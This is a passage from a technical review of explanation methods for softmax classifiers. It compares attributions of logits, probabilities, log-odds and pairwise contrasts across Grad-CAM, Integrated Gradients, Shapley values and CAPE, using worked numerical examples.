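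Lerma and Lucas present three examples as a proof of concept. The small number hardly matters for the probability maps, because the algebra guarantees that they stay the same in any image. The highlighted corner is harder to explain. Standard Grad-CAM averages gradients over the grid, so it would spread the effect of the corner cell and highlight wherever the total activation is largest. HiResCAM skips the averaging, so it would be expected to concentrate the highlight in the corner. With either method, the shift adds the same pattern to every class's map.

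The alteration requires no retraining and no change to the input images. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone with access to a model repository could use it to undermine confidence in a model, and that users would have trouble noticing because the predictions stay the same. They distinguish it from a "Clever Hans" effect, where a network recognises horses by a watermark on the photographs. In that case, a heatmap that highlights the watermark exposes a real fault in the network, whereas the corner highlighted for the altered VGG19 reveals nothing about how it classifies.

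Further training would not remove the added term either, because the loss does not depend on t and so no gradient flows back through the new connection.

### The conserved mean of the class weights

Lerma and Lucas added the large shift to VGG19 themselves. In their comparison of scores before and after the softmax, they suggest that ordinary training could have a similar effect, because two training runs might produce networks with the same probabilities but different logit gradients. If two features each move all the logits by the same amount, neither affects any probability. Even so, the first feature might get the larger logit attribution in one run and the second feature in another. They give no example of this, and the way the last layer learns limits how far it can happen.

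In most classifiers, the last layer computes each logit as z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where h is the list of activations in the layer below and w_k is the weight vector of class k. For one training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w_k is

(p_k − y_k) h

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The p_k and the y_k each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent subtracts the same multiple of each gradient from the corresponding weight vector. The mean of the weight vectors, w̄, therefore keeps its initial value throughout training, whatever the data.

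Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, published this result as one of several conservation laws that follow from symmetries of the loss. They also showed that weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, makes the mean fall exponentially towards zero, because the gradient of the loss does not change the mean. When they trained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the last-layer weights, summed over the classes, followed the predicted curves almost perfectly.

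How much the mean shrinks depends on the training settings. At a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.005 reduces it to 0.7 per cent of its initial value in 10,000 steps, while a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves 90 per cent.

Kunin and colleagues studied how networks learn and did not apply the result to attributions. The consequence for attributions is a derivation from it. Averaging the logits over all classes gives z̄ = w̄ · h + b̄, so the target's logit splits into two parts:

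z_t = (z_t − z̄) + z̄

A shift can change z̄ but not the part in brackets, which compares the target with the average class. The input affects z̄ only through w̄ · h, so if w̄ is close to zero, the attribution of z̄ almost vanishes and the logit attribution is already close to a contrast with the average class. This holds for attributions to pixels as well as to the last hidden layer, however many layers lie between them.

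The mean of the class weight vectors usually starts small if there are many classes. When the initial weights are independent random numbers centred on zero, the mean of C vectors is typically 1/√C times as long as a single vector, which is about 3 per cent for 1,000 classes but 71 per cent for two. Training then moves the class vectors apart without moving their mean, so the mean becomes smaller relative to them.

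Plain gradient descent starting at zero could not have produced the biography classifier's invented weights. It would keep each word's weights adding up to zero across the classes, but the weights for "clinic" add up to 9. A classifier with the same probabilities, but with weights that add up to zero, would give "clinic" 0, "ward" 1.33, "operation" 0 and "teeth" −0.67 in the nurse logit. These values are two thirds of the weighted contrasts, because nurse's two rivals are equally probable in this biography.

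Wang and Wang report a result that fits this account. On photographs of 200 bird species, they subtracted the average Grad-CAM map of the 199 rival classes from the target's map and found the result "almost the same" as the original. If the maps of all 200 classes average to zero, the average rival map is −1/199 times the target's map, so subtracting it only multiplies the target's map by 200/199. Wang and Wang attribute the similarity to the large denominator and to positive and negative maps cancelling each other, and a zero mean also implies this cancellation. However, they judged the similarity by eye and did not measure the mean of the class weights.

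Even a centred logit measures something different from the probability. Suppose that 100 of a network's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and that a snout adds 1 to the logit of every breed and 0 to the rest. The average effect is 0.1, so the snout contributes 0.9 to the logit for "boxer" relative to the average class. But if the only other classes with substantial probability are also dog breeds, the snout has almost no effect on the probability of "boxer".

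### Adaptive optimisers, new heads and tied embeddings

Many networks are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this breaks the conservation. The gradients still sum to zero over the classes, but Adam scales each class's gradients differently, so the updates need not sum to zero.

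In language models, each class is a possible next token (a word or part of a word) and w_k is that token's output vector. Rare tokens typically have smaller gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps relative to those of common tokens. In models with 125 to 760 million parameters, the length of the mean output vector was 63 to 82 per cent of the average length of the output vectors. With a modified Adam that uses the same scaling for the whole vocabulary, the figure was 1 to 3 per cent. A logit attribution in the models trained with standard Adam may therefore contain a large component that has no effect on any prediction.

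Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) address the same drift in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, but their reason is that very large logits cause rounding errors that can disrupt training. They found that h tends to align with the mean output vector, which pushes the mean logit away from zero. A common safeguard, z-loss, penalises the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator, but it does not force the mean logit to zero. It also breaks shift invariance during training, so the conservation law no longer applies even under plain gradient descent.

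Their remedy subtracts the mean output vector from every output vector after each training step, which leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. One could also do this once to a finished model before computing attributions. Each single-logit attribution would then be a contrast between that class and the average class. Shrikumar and colleagues made the same correction for DeepLIFT.

With two outputs, the mean stays fixed even under Adam. The two classes' gradients are exact opposites, so their squares are equal, Adam scales them equally and the updates cancel. This follows from the general condition stated by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, that the scaling must be equal across classes. The updates still cancel if weight decay acts directly on the weights, but the decay shrinks the mean. If the penalty on large weights is part of the loss instead, it enters Adam's gradient estimates,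 and the two classes' gradients are no longer exact opposites.

For two classes, z_1 − z̄ equals half of z_1 − z_2. When the mean is small, the attribution of either logit is therefore close to half that of the pairwise contrast. This may explain why logits and probabilities have nearly identical attributions in some two-class text models.

Fine-tuning can leave the mean too large for this. Users often add a randomly initialised last layer, or "head", to a pretrained network and train briefly at a low learning rate. The differences between the class vectors may then not become much larger than the initial mean, which for two classes starts at 71 per cent of a typical vector's length. In that case, part of each logit attribution would depend on the head's random initialisation. Comparing the lengths of w̄ and w_t − w̄ is a quick check for this problem, and initialising the head at zero avoids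 it.

Tied embeddings are a further exception. Many language models use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so these vectors also receive gradients from the input side, which need not sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk assume tied vectors but analyse only the output-layer gradients, so their proof for plain gradient descent does not rule out some drift from the input side.

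### Whether a logit can measure evidence for one class

Simonyan and colleagues had a good reason to prefer logits for synthesising class images, since an optimiser could raise the probability of "goose" just by removing whatever resembles a swan. Attributions can have the same problem. The word "engine" raised the probability of "nurse" even though it lowered the logits of all three occupations. Someone who wants to know which words the model associates with nursing would not expect "engine" on the list, and it is not on the list when the logit is attributed.

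Logit maps can also help to locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues combined theirs with colour-based segmentation to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, using a network trained with only image labels. Their top-five error was 46.4 per cent, well behind the winner's 29.9 per cent but better than the 50.0 per cent of their entry from the year before, which had been trained with marked object locations. They did not run the same test with probability maps.

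But a softmax-trained logit does not isolate one class in the way this argument requires. The weights of "engine" are −1 for nurse and −3 for each of the two rivals. Adding 3 to all of them gives 2 for nurse and 0 for each rival, and leaves every probability unchanged. The word now counts in favour of nurse and against no class. The training loss is the same for both classifiers, so it gives no reason to prefer one reading of "engine" over the other.

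Training with cross-entropy also puts evidence about the rival classes into the target's own weights, so the target's logit already reflects some of the competition. For each dentist's biography, gradient descent lowers the nurse weights of the words in it, in proportion to the probability that the model gives to nurse. This is how "teeth" can end up with −0.67 in the nurse logit when the weights start at zero.

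### A separate sigmoid branch

Oh and Noh, in *Beyond Softmax* (2025), accept that softmax training leaves the level of the logits undetermined, and train a second set of scores for the heatmaps. They describe two distortions. In an "additive logit shift", adding a constant to one channel's weight for every class brightens or dims the heatmap wherever that channel is active. In a "sign collapse", subtracting a large constant from the weights turns positive contributions negative, so the highlighted regions vanish. Both distortions follow from softmax's shift invariance, with constants of opposite sign.

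One method adds a second head to a trained network, with the same structure as the original but newly initialized weights and a separate sigmoid for each class instead of a softmax. Only the new head is trained. It learns to predict whether each class is present, with extra weight on positive examples because each image is a positive example for only one class. The original head still predicts the class, and the heatmap is computed from the new head's score for that class, with negative channel weights set to zero.

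A sigmoid score does have a fixed level, because adding 5 to the logit changes the sigmoid's output. The weighting in the loss also gives zero a meaning. If all C classes are equally common, an ideal branch would produce a logit equal to the log-odds of the class plus log(C − 1). A logit of zero would then mean that the image leaves the probability of the class at its prior value of 1/C.

The evidence is still comparative, since "no" means the image belongs to one of the other classes in the dataset. A dog's snout would count in favour of "boxer" because most of the other classes are not dogs. An ideal softmax classifier would have the same log-odds, so explaining its log-odds would give the same gradients without a second branch. Real heads are not ideal, so the gradients could differ. Oh and Noh's main tables compare the new branch only with the unmodified softmax maps, so they do not show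 whether it improves on the log-odds or on subtracting the mean class weight.

Oh and Noh tested the branch with five heatmap methods and two networks on photographs of birds and cars. They multiplied each image by its heatmap, then recorded the average drop in the predicted class's score and how often the score rose. A smaller drop is better, and the average drop improved in 17 of 20 comparisons.

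| Network and images | Method | Average drop, softmax (%) | Average drop, sigmoid branch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | Grad-CAM | 38.88 | 35.66 |
| VGG-16, birds | LayerCAM | 37.19 | 41.58 |
| VGG-16, cars | Grad-CAM | 56.10 | 9.96 |
| VGG-16, cars | CAM | 31.45 | 43.58 |
| ResNet-50, birds | Grad-CAM | 46.38 | 19.07 |
| ResNet-50, cars | Grad-CAM | 29.53 | 3.66 |

CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, takes its channel weights directly from the last layer. The largest deterioration was for CAM on cars with VGG-16, but Oh and Noh acknowledge only the smaller reversals in their discussion. The score rose more often with the new branch in 18 of 20 comparisons.

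The results for locating objects in ImageNet photographs were less consistent. With VGG-16, the share of images in which Grad-CAM found the object and the network named it correctly rose from 37.0 to 44.7 per cent, while CAM stayed at 43.1. With ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, CAM improved by almost 2 points and Grad-CAM fell by just under 1.

These gains do not show that shifts had distorted the original maps. If the original heads were trained by gradient descent with weight decay, the mean of their class weights should have been small, leaving little distortion to remove. The new branch is also trained further with a different loss and discards negative weights, and either change could alter the heatmaps. Because the sigmoid branch is a different classifier from the softmax head that chose the class, its heatmap may accurately show what the branch relies on and still give the wrong reason for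 the softmax head's decision.

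## Saturation, baselines and methods that average over inputs

The gradient of a probability contains the factor p_t (1 − p_t), which is at most 0.25 and approaches zero as the probability nears 0 or 1. At a probability of 0.99 the factor is about 0.01, so a small change to any feature hardly changes the probability, even if the feature strongly distinguishes the target from the other classes. Researchers call this saturation, and it is the reason they most often give for explaining logits instead.

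### A factor shared by all features

Because every feature shares the factor, in exact arithmetic saturation only makes a heatmap fainter, and rescaling restores it completely.

However, rounding on a computer can change the map of a probability. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 gave a photograph a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ for "axolotl", a kind of salamander. The Grad-CAM map of the logit highlighted the animal, but the map of the probability did not. Cai attributes this to vanishing gradients, but a tiny gradient would not by itself spoil a rescaled map. Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer rounds this probability to exactly 1. The derivative with respect to the target's logit, p_t (1 − p_t), is then computed as exactly zero. The derivatives with respect to the rivals' logits, −p_t p_s, are tiny but not zero, because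 32-bit numbers can represent very small values. The backward pass therefore loses the target's contribution and keeps only the terms subtracted for the rivals, which gives a different map.

Display software can also hide very small attributions. It often rescales a map by dividing it by its maximum plus a small constant, which avoids division by zero. If the constant is 10⁻⁷ and the map peaks at 10⁻¹⁵, the picture stays blank.

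Averages over many inputs suffer even without rounding, since they favour features from inputs the model was unsure about.

### Log-probability and log-odds as remedies

The logarithm of the probability has the factor 1 − p_t, and the log-odds have no factor at all.

| Probability of the target | Factor for probability | Factor for log-probability | Factor for log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
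| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 |

The log-probability restores the gradients only of classes the model considers unlikely. For a confident prediction, its gradient vanishes as fast as the probability's, so the axolotl example would produce the same rounding error.

*GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs that combine several kinds of data, some of which may be missing, scores pieces of evidence by gradients. It uses the logit of the predicted class rather than the log-probability because the gradient of the negative log-probability can be very small when the prediction is confident. To support this choice, it cites Sundararajan and colleagues among methods that work before the softmax, although they defined Integrated Gradients on probabilities. The log-odds would also have avoided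 the factor that makes this gradient small, while keeping the comparison with rival classes that a single logit omits.

This advantage requires computing the log-odds directly from the logits, so that the derivative with respect to the target logit is exactly 1 and does not depend on a rounded probability. Computing log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) from a stored probability of 1 means dividing by zero.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for attributing a language model's output to its internal components, also explains logits rather than probabilities. The relevance passed back through the final softmax would vanish for confident predictions, and any error at that step would spread through the entire network. The paper mentions temperature scaling as a possible way to ease the problem but leaves it for later work. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number before the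 softmax, which lowers the confidence and so reduces this vanishing. But it also evens out the weights on the rivals, so the user would get a visible map of a slightly different comparison between classes. For example, two rivals with logits of 5 and 1 carry 0.982 and 0.018 of the weight, which become 0.731 and 0.269 after the logits are divided by 4.

### The ReST score

Cai's own remedy is the Residual Softmax Target-Class score, or ReST, which adds the logit to the log-probability:

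ReST = z_t + log p_t

Its gradient is the sum of the two gradients:

∇ReST = ∇z_t + (1 − p_t) [∇z_t − Σ_{s≠t} a_s ∇z_s]

For a confident prediction the second term disappears and the logit gradient remains, so the map of the axolotl stays visible. The network was less certain about a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat. With "tiger cat" as the target, Grad-CAM with ReST highlighted only the cat, while the logit map also covered the dog.

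ReST also has the weaknesses of its logit term. The table shows ReST applied to the earlier biography of a nurse, for which the model gave the class "nurse" a probability of 0.576.

| Word | Nurse logit | Log-probability | ReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "ward" | 2 | 0.848 | 2.848 |
| "operation" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "teeth" | 0 | −0.424 | −0.424 |

"Clinic" still comes first, and adding 5 to its weight for every occupation, as before, would raise its ReST score to 8. The more confident the model is, the less ReST reflects the competition between classes.

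Cai compared the three scores by running Grad-CAM with ResNet-18 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The average drop, which Oh and Noh also used, is the loss of probability when only the highlighted parts remain. The drop in deletion is the loss when those parts are removed, and complexity is the average brightness of the heatmap. ADCC combines the average drop, the complexity and a measure of the map's consistency. In the published ablation, the ReST row repeats the figures for ShapleyCAM, another method in the paper, so the last row here uses the Grad-CAM figures from the main comparison, which are nearly the same.

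| Explained quantity | Average drop (lower is better) | Drop in deletion (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30.20 | 42.20 | 27.58 | 77.80 |
| Probability | 32.55 | 38.89 | 28.87 | 76.38 |
| ReST | 18.73 | 51.89 | 38.84 | 77.10 |

ReST scores far better on both drop measures, but its maps are about two fifths brighter than the logit maps. A brighter map keeps more of the image in the first test and removes more of it in the second, so both scores would improve even if the extra area were badly chosen. Cai warns that a fake method highlighting nearly the whole image gets almost perfect scores on several such measures. The plain logit scores best on ADCC, which penalises brightness.

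The size of the gap is also odd. For confident predictions, the ReST map is almost identical to the logit map, so nearly all the improvement would have to come from images the network was unsure about. Cai suggests that the logit and probability maps complement each other. This may be right, but the ablation does not separate confident images from uncertain ones. It also leaves out the log-odds, which are the obvious alternative to compare against.

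### Scale factors along a path

Integrated Gradients handles saturation by averaging gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, illustrates this with the function 1 − exp(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. The average gradient over the interval is 0.993, so the method attributes the full increase to the feature. This also works when the saturation happens inside the network, for instance in a hidden unit, where explaining the logit instead of the probability would not help.

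Scale factors matter when a method averages over inputs, because they no longer cancel. This is why taking the logarithm of the probability changed Lerma and Lucas's map from RSI Grad-CAM, a path method, but hardly changed their Grad-CAM map. Suppose the target's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 along the series of images between the baseline and the photograph. If the method explains the probability, images with probabilities near 0.5 get the most weight and the two ends get equal weight. If it explains the log-probability, the gradient at 0.1 gets nine times the weight of the gradient at 0.9, so the map mostly reflects faint images where the target's probability is still low.

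Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for path methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) offers some support for using probabilities with path methods. It introduces a path that adds coarse image structure before fine detail, and attributes the probability. The method was also tested on the logit using DiffID, which inserts and deletes pixels in the order of their attributions. Switching to the logit lowered the score in all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers, by 0.129 on average, but did not change the ranking of the competing methods. The paper's explanation, that saturated logits give tiny or unstable gradients, is wrong because logits are unbounded and the softmax is what saturates. A more likely reason is that such tests usually record probabilities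 or accuracy, which favours a map of the probability.

### Integrated Gradients and competition that has already ended

The path changes more than the scale. Applied to a probability, Integrated Gradients averages the whole gradient formula:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ p_t (1 − p_t) [∂z_t/∂x_i − Σ_{s≠t} a_s ∂z_s/∂x_i] dα

The probabilities and the weights a_s take their values at the point α on the path, so the method also averages the rivals' weights. Consider a new biography and a linear classifier with these invented contributions, which add up to logits of 6, 5 and 1:

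| Word | Nurse logit | Surgeon logit | Dentist logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "hospital" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| "ward" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline is an input of zeros, where all logits are 0. At the point α the logits are 6α, 5α and α.

| Point on the path | Probability of nurse | Surgeon's share of the rival weight | Dentist's share | Factor p_t (1 − p_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.222 |
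| α = 0.25 | 0.484 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.250 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.241 |
| α = 1 | 0.727 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.198 |

At the end of the path, which is the biography itself, surgeon is almost the only rival. Dentist's share averages 0.174 along the path when weighted by the factor, almost ten times its share at the end. The next table shows how this averaging affects the two words that matter, and "clinic" gets zero in every row.

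| Method and explained quantity | "hospital" | "ward" | Dentist's share of the rival weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, probability | 0.014 | 0.198 | 0.018 |
| Integrated Gradients, probability | 0.162 | 0.232 | 0.174 |
| Integrated Gradients, log-probability | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.205 |
| Integrated Gradients, log-odds | 0.675 | 1.000 | 0.169 |

"Hospital" supports nurse and surgeon equally, so it doesn't help separate the two leading occupations, and the gradient at the input assigns it almost no attribution. Integrated Gradients assigns it 0.162 because the word put nurse ahead of dentist early on the path. Nurse's growing lead over dentist accounts for slightly more than half of the total rise of 0.394 in nurse's probability.

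This result is correct. Deleting "hospital" would leave logits of 2, 1 and 1, with dentist level with surgeon again, and the probability of nurse would fall by 0.151, close to the attribution. The method explains how the prediction rose from one third to 0.727, and part of that rise came from beating dentist. The result misleads only someone who takes it as the reason nurse beat surgeon. Switching to the log-odds doesn't prevent this, because the rivals' weights still vary along the path. The difference between the nurse and surgeon logits has no such weights, and gives "hospital" 0 and "ward" 1 for any path.

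When the classifier is more confident, the attributions depend even less on how it behaves near the actual input. If all the contributions were ten times as large, the probability of nurse would reach 0.993 halfway along the path, and the first half of the path would supply 99 per cent of the total attribution. The attributions would then mainly describe how the classifier responds to faint versions of the biography, and would depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

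### Homogeneous networks with a softmax on top

Wang and Wang list Integrated Gradients among the methods their weighted contrast covers. Their argument relies on ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that layers usually add. Such a network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive number τ multiplies every logit by τ. Each logit therefore has the same gradient at every point on a straight line from zero to the input. Averaging the gradient along this line changes nothing, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals input times gradient.

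This holds for the logits but not for the probabilities. Halving the logits 6, 5 and 1 lowers the probability of nurse from 0.727 to 0.592, while half would be 0.364. At the zero baseline the probability is one third, but a homogeneous function must be 0 there.

The linear biography classifier has no biases, so it meets Wang and Wang's condition, and it shows where the extension fails. Integrated Gradients of each logit returns the contributions in the first table. Their weighted contrast, with the weights at the actual input, is 0.072 for "hospital" and 1 for "ward". Integrated Gradients of the probability gives 0.162 and 0.232. The ratio of "hospital" to "ward" is therefore 0.07 for the weighted contrast and 0.70 for the probability, so the two results are not proportional, whereas with plain gradients they are.

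The equivalence still holds with two classes. The single rival has all the weight everywhere on the path, and in a homogeneous network the difference between the two logit gradients is constant there, so only the scale factor varies. With more classes, attributing the probability and contrasting the logit attributions are different methods, and researchers have to state which one they used. Most practical networks also have biases, so the shortcut is only an approximation even for their logits.

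### Shapley values in probability and in log-odds

Shapley values don't use gradients, but they also average over inputs, which are versions of the original with some features set to their baseline values. For example, a model might have a sigmoid output and two features that each add 4 to the logit. With neither feature present, the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Adding one feature raises the probability to 0.982, and adding both raises it to 0.9997.

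Removing one feature from the complete input therefore lowers the probability by only 0.018. When the features are added one at a time, the first raises the probability by 0.482 and the second by 0.018, whichever order is used. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25, which is its fair share of the total rise of 0.5 because the features are symmetric. A user who reads 0.25 as the effect of deleting the feature will overestimate that effect fourteenfold.

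In log-odds, each feature in the example adds 4 whether it is added first or second, so its Shapley value, its effect when added alone and the effect of removing it are all 4.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) uses log-odds for this reason. It audits models that decide in a single pass. In one example, a hospital triage note contains two redundant warning signs, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper's method, S1-SHAP, applies KernelSHAP to the log-odds and needs only the reported probabilities, not the logits. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for many subsets of features.

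The audit's criticism that probabilities artificially compress the attributions applies more to single deletions than to Shapley values. If removing the second sign as well lowered the log-odds by another 1.7, the probability would drop to 0.75, and each sign's Shapley value would be 0.12, more than twice the 0.046 from deleting one sign. Shapley values computed on probabilities still depend on how much other evidence there is, so they are hard to compare between patients.

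Log-odds have a drawback too, because they magnify differences of no practical importance. Raising a probability from 0.9999 to 0.999999 adds 4.6 to the log-odds, more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.98. If a decision depends on whether the probability exceeds 0.9, an attribution in log-odds may give most of the credit to features the decision did not need.

With three or more classes, S1-SHAP uses the log-odds of the predicted class against all the others together, and these are not additive even for a linear model. Suppose all three occupations (nurse, surgeon and dentist) start with equal logits, "operation" adds 2 to surgeon and "teeth" adds 2 to dentist. The word added first lowers the log-odds of nurse by 1.43, and the second lowers them by only 0.57, because another class already has a higher logit than nurse. Each word's Shapley value is −1, the average of these two effects.

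### Shapley values for a whole probability vector

*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) attributes the entire list of probabilities, so there is no need to choose one class or one foil. It uses Aitchison geometry, a system of arithmetic for quantities that sum to one, in which only the ratios between the parts carry information. Adding two lists in this geometry means multiplying them entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to one.

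Each feature's attribution, called a Shapley composition, is then itself a list of positive numbers that sum to one. The paper proves that this is the only attribution that satisfies the counterparts of the usual Shapley axioms in this geometry. For the linear classifier with a zero baseline, the compositions follow from applying the softmax to each word's contributions:

| | Nurse | Surgeon | Dentist |
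|---|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| "hospital" | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| "ward" | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Combined prediction | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |

Multiplying the three rows and rescaling gives the last row. A word that supports all the classes equally gets equal numbers, and adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. The logarithm of the ratio between any two entries in a row is the word's Shapley value for the difference between those two logits, so "hospital" adds 0 to the nurse logit minus the surgeon logit, and 4 to the nurse logit minus the dentist logit. The table therefore gives each pairwise contrast separately, without mixing them in proportions that depend on the path.

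The drawback is that every feature gets one number per class. That is manageable for three occupations, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a user would have to choose a few anyway.

### CAPE's split of a probability over image regions

None of these methods splits a probability into parts that each depend on one feature alone, because the softmax does not distribute over a sum. In *CAPE*, Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues encountered this problem in image networks that average their last feature grid before classifying. Each logit in these networks is exactly the average of the region scores that the older CAM method displays. But the softmax of an average is not the average of the regions' softmaxes, and they conclude that a region's exact contribution to the original probability is intractable.

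The CAPE layer therefore changes the classifier. It first applies a softmax over the classes in each region, which gives every region its own class probabilities. A second softmax, over the regions, weights each region according to its average score across all classes. The probability of a class is the weighted sum of its regional probabilities, so each region's share of it is known exactly.

Since these shares are in units of probability, users can subtract one class's map from another's. In one photograph of a dog, CAPE gave Siberian husky 12.8 per cent and Alaskan malamute 10.9 per cent, and the difference between their maps shows how much each region contributes to husky's lead of 1.9 percentage points. The subtraction is also necessary because no share can be negative, so a patch of snow that fits every class equally well still adds something to husky.

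CAPE's maps of competing classes overlap much less than CAM's. On ImageNet photographs, the highlighted areas for the two most probable classes had an average overlap (intersection divided by union) of 84 per cent with CAM, but 11 per cent with a CAPE layer fitted to a trained ResNet-50. CAPE did worse than CAM on the test that keeps only the highlighted area, with an average drop of 17.5 per cent compared with 12.6. Chowdhury and colleagues also offer the variant μ-CAPE, which computes its map from the scores before the softmax and so restores the regions that the classes share. It did about as well as CAM on that test, but its values no longer add up to the probability.

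The additive split also costs some accuracy:

| Images | Original classifier (%) | CAPE fitted to the finished network (%) | CAPE trained alongside the network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.13 | 74.42 | 74.64 |
| Birds, 200 classes | 83.34 | 82.12 | 82.19 |
| Blood cells, 2 classes | 90.5 | 90.3 | 89.8 |

The weights on the regions depend on the average score over all classes, which softmax training leaves undetermined. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the new layer to a finished ImageNet network without further training, the network's accuracy was 74.01 per cent, the same as that of a version that weighted all regions equally. This would be expected if the mean of the 1,000 class weight vectors was near zero, because the average score would then hardly differ between regions. The two versions did differ with 200 classes and with 2 classes. Training the layer gives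 the average score a role it did not have in the original classifier.

The original and CAPE layers also disagree on a non-negligible number of images, even when they share the rest of the network, so Chowdhury and colleagues advise against using CAPE to explain the original classifier's decisions.

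## Which alternative is being compared

A softmax attribution gives each feature a single number that reflects a comparison between the target and all the other classes at once. This answers the question "why nurse and not the others together?" But someone who asks about a classification often has one alternative in mind, and the same feature can favour the target over one class and count against it relative to another.

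### Opposite effects that cancel

In the biography with logits of 6 for nurse and 5 each for surgeon and dentist, the word "operation" had an attribution of zero for the nurse probability. The tables below compare nurse separately with surgeon and dentist.

| Nurse rather than surgeon | Nurse logit | Surgeon logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "ward" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "operation" | 1 | 2 | −1 |
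| "teeth" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| Nurse rather than dentist | Nurse logit | Dentist logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "ward" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "operation" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "teeth" | 0 | 2 | −2 |

"Operation" is evidence against nurse when the alternative is surgeon (−1) and for nurse when the alternative is dentist (+1). Surgeon and dentist are equally probable, so the softmax gradient averages the two values to zero. "Clinic" also scores zero, because it supports all three occupations equally. The attribution map for the nurse probability does not distinguish these two cases.

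Deleting each word in turn does distinguish them. Without "clinic", every probability stays the same. Without "operation", surgeon falls from 0.212 to 0.063, and dentist rises to 0.468, equal to nurse.

A classifier with C classes has C − 1 pairwise contrasts for each target and feature, but a probability map contains only one weighted average of them. Contrasts of −5 and +5 would also have given "operation" a zero, so a reader can't identify the rival class from the map. The average preserves all the information only when there are two classes, because there is then just one contrast.

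### Ratios and differences of probabilities

Naming a foil f removes the averaging. The probabilities of t and f have the same denominator, which cancels from their ratio:

p_t / p_f = exp(z_t) / exp(z_f) = exp(z_t − z_f)

Taking logarithms gives

log(p_t / p_f) = z_t − z_f

This holds exactly for any softmax classifier with any number of classes. The pairwise contrast depends only on the logits of the two classes, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. No factor shrinks it when the model is confident. One backward pass from the difference computes its gradient.

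The same identity lets us recover the pairwise contrast from two probability maps. Dividing each class's gradient by its probability gives the gradient of its log-probability, and subtracting the foil's result from the target's leaves ∇z_t − ∇z_f. For "operation", with nurse as target and surgeon as foil, this is 0 / 0.576 − 0.212 / 0.212 = −1. This requires the original values, because rescaling each map to its own maximum removes their relative scale.

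Subtracting the probabilities themselves does not isolate the pair. The gradient of the difference is

∇(p_t − p_f) = p_t ∇z_t − p_f ∇z_f − (p_t − p_f) Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

The sum runs over all classes, so a third class s contributes −(p_t − p_f) p_s ∇z_s. This term is zero for every s only if the target and foil are equally probable.

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, use another quantity to answer questions such as "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" They apply Grad-CAM to the cross-entropy loss, computed as if the foil (here, flamingo) were the correct class. That loss is −log p_f, so the predicted class affects it only through the softmax denominator, which includes every class. The table compares the three quantities for nurse and surgeon.

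| Word | Nurse logit minus surgeon logit | Gradient of nurse probability minus surgeon probability | Gradient of −log surgeon probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "ward" | 2 | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| "operation" | −1 | −0.21 | −1 |
| "teeth" | 0 | −0.15 | 0.42 |

"Teeth" supports only dentist and has no bearing on the choice between nurse and surgeon. It lowers both their probabilities in the same proportion, but nurse's probability is higher and so falls further. This narrows the gap between them, and the word gets −0.15. In the last column it gets +0.42 because anything that supports dentist lowers the probability of surgeon. That score would make "teeth" look like a reason for choosing nurse rather than surgeon.

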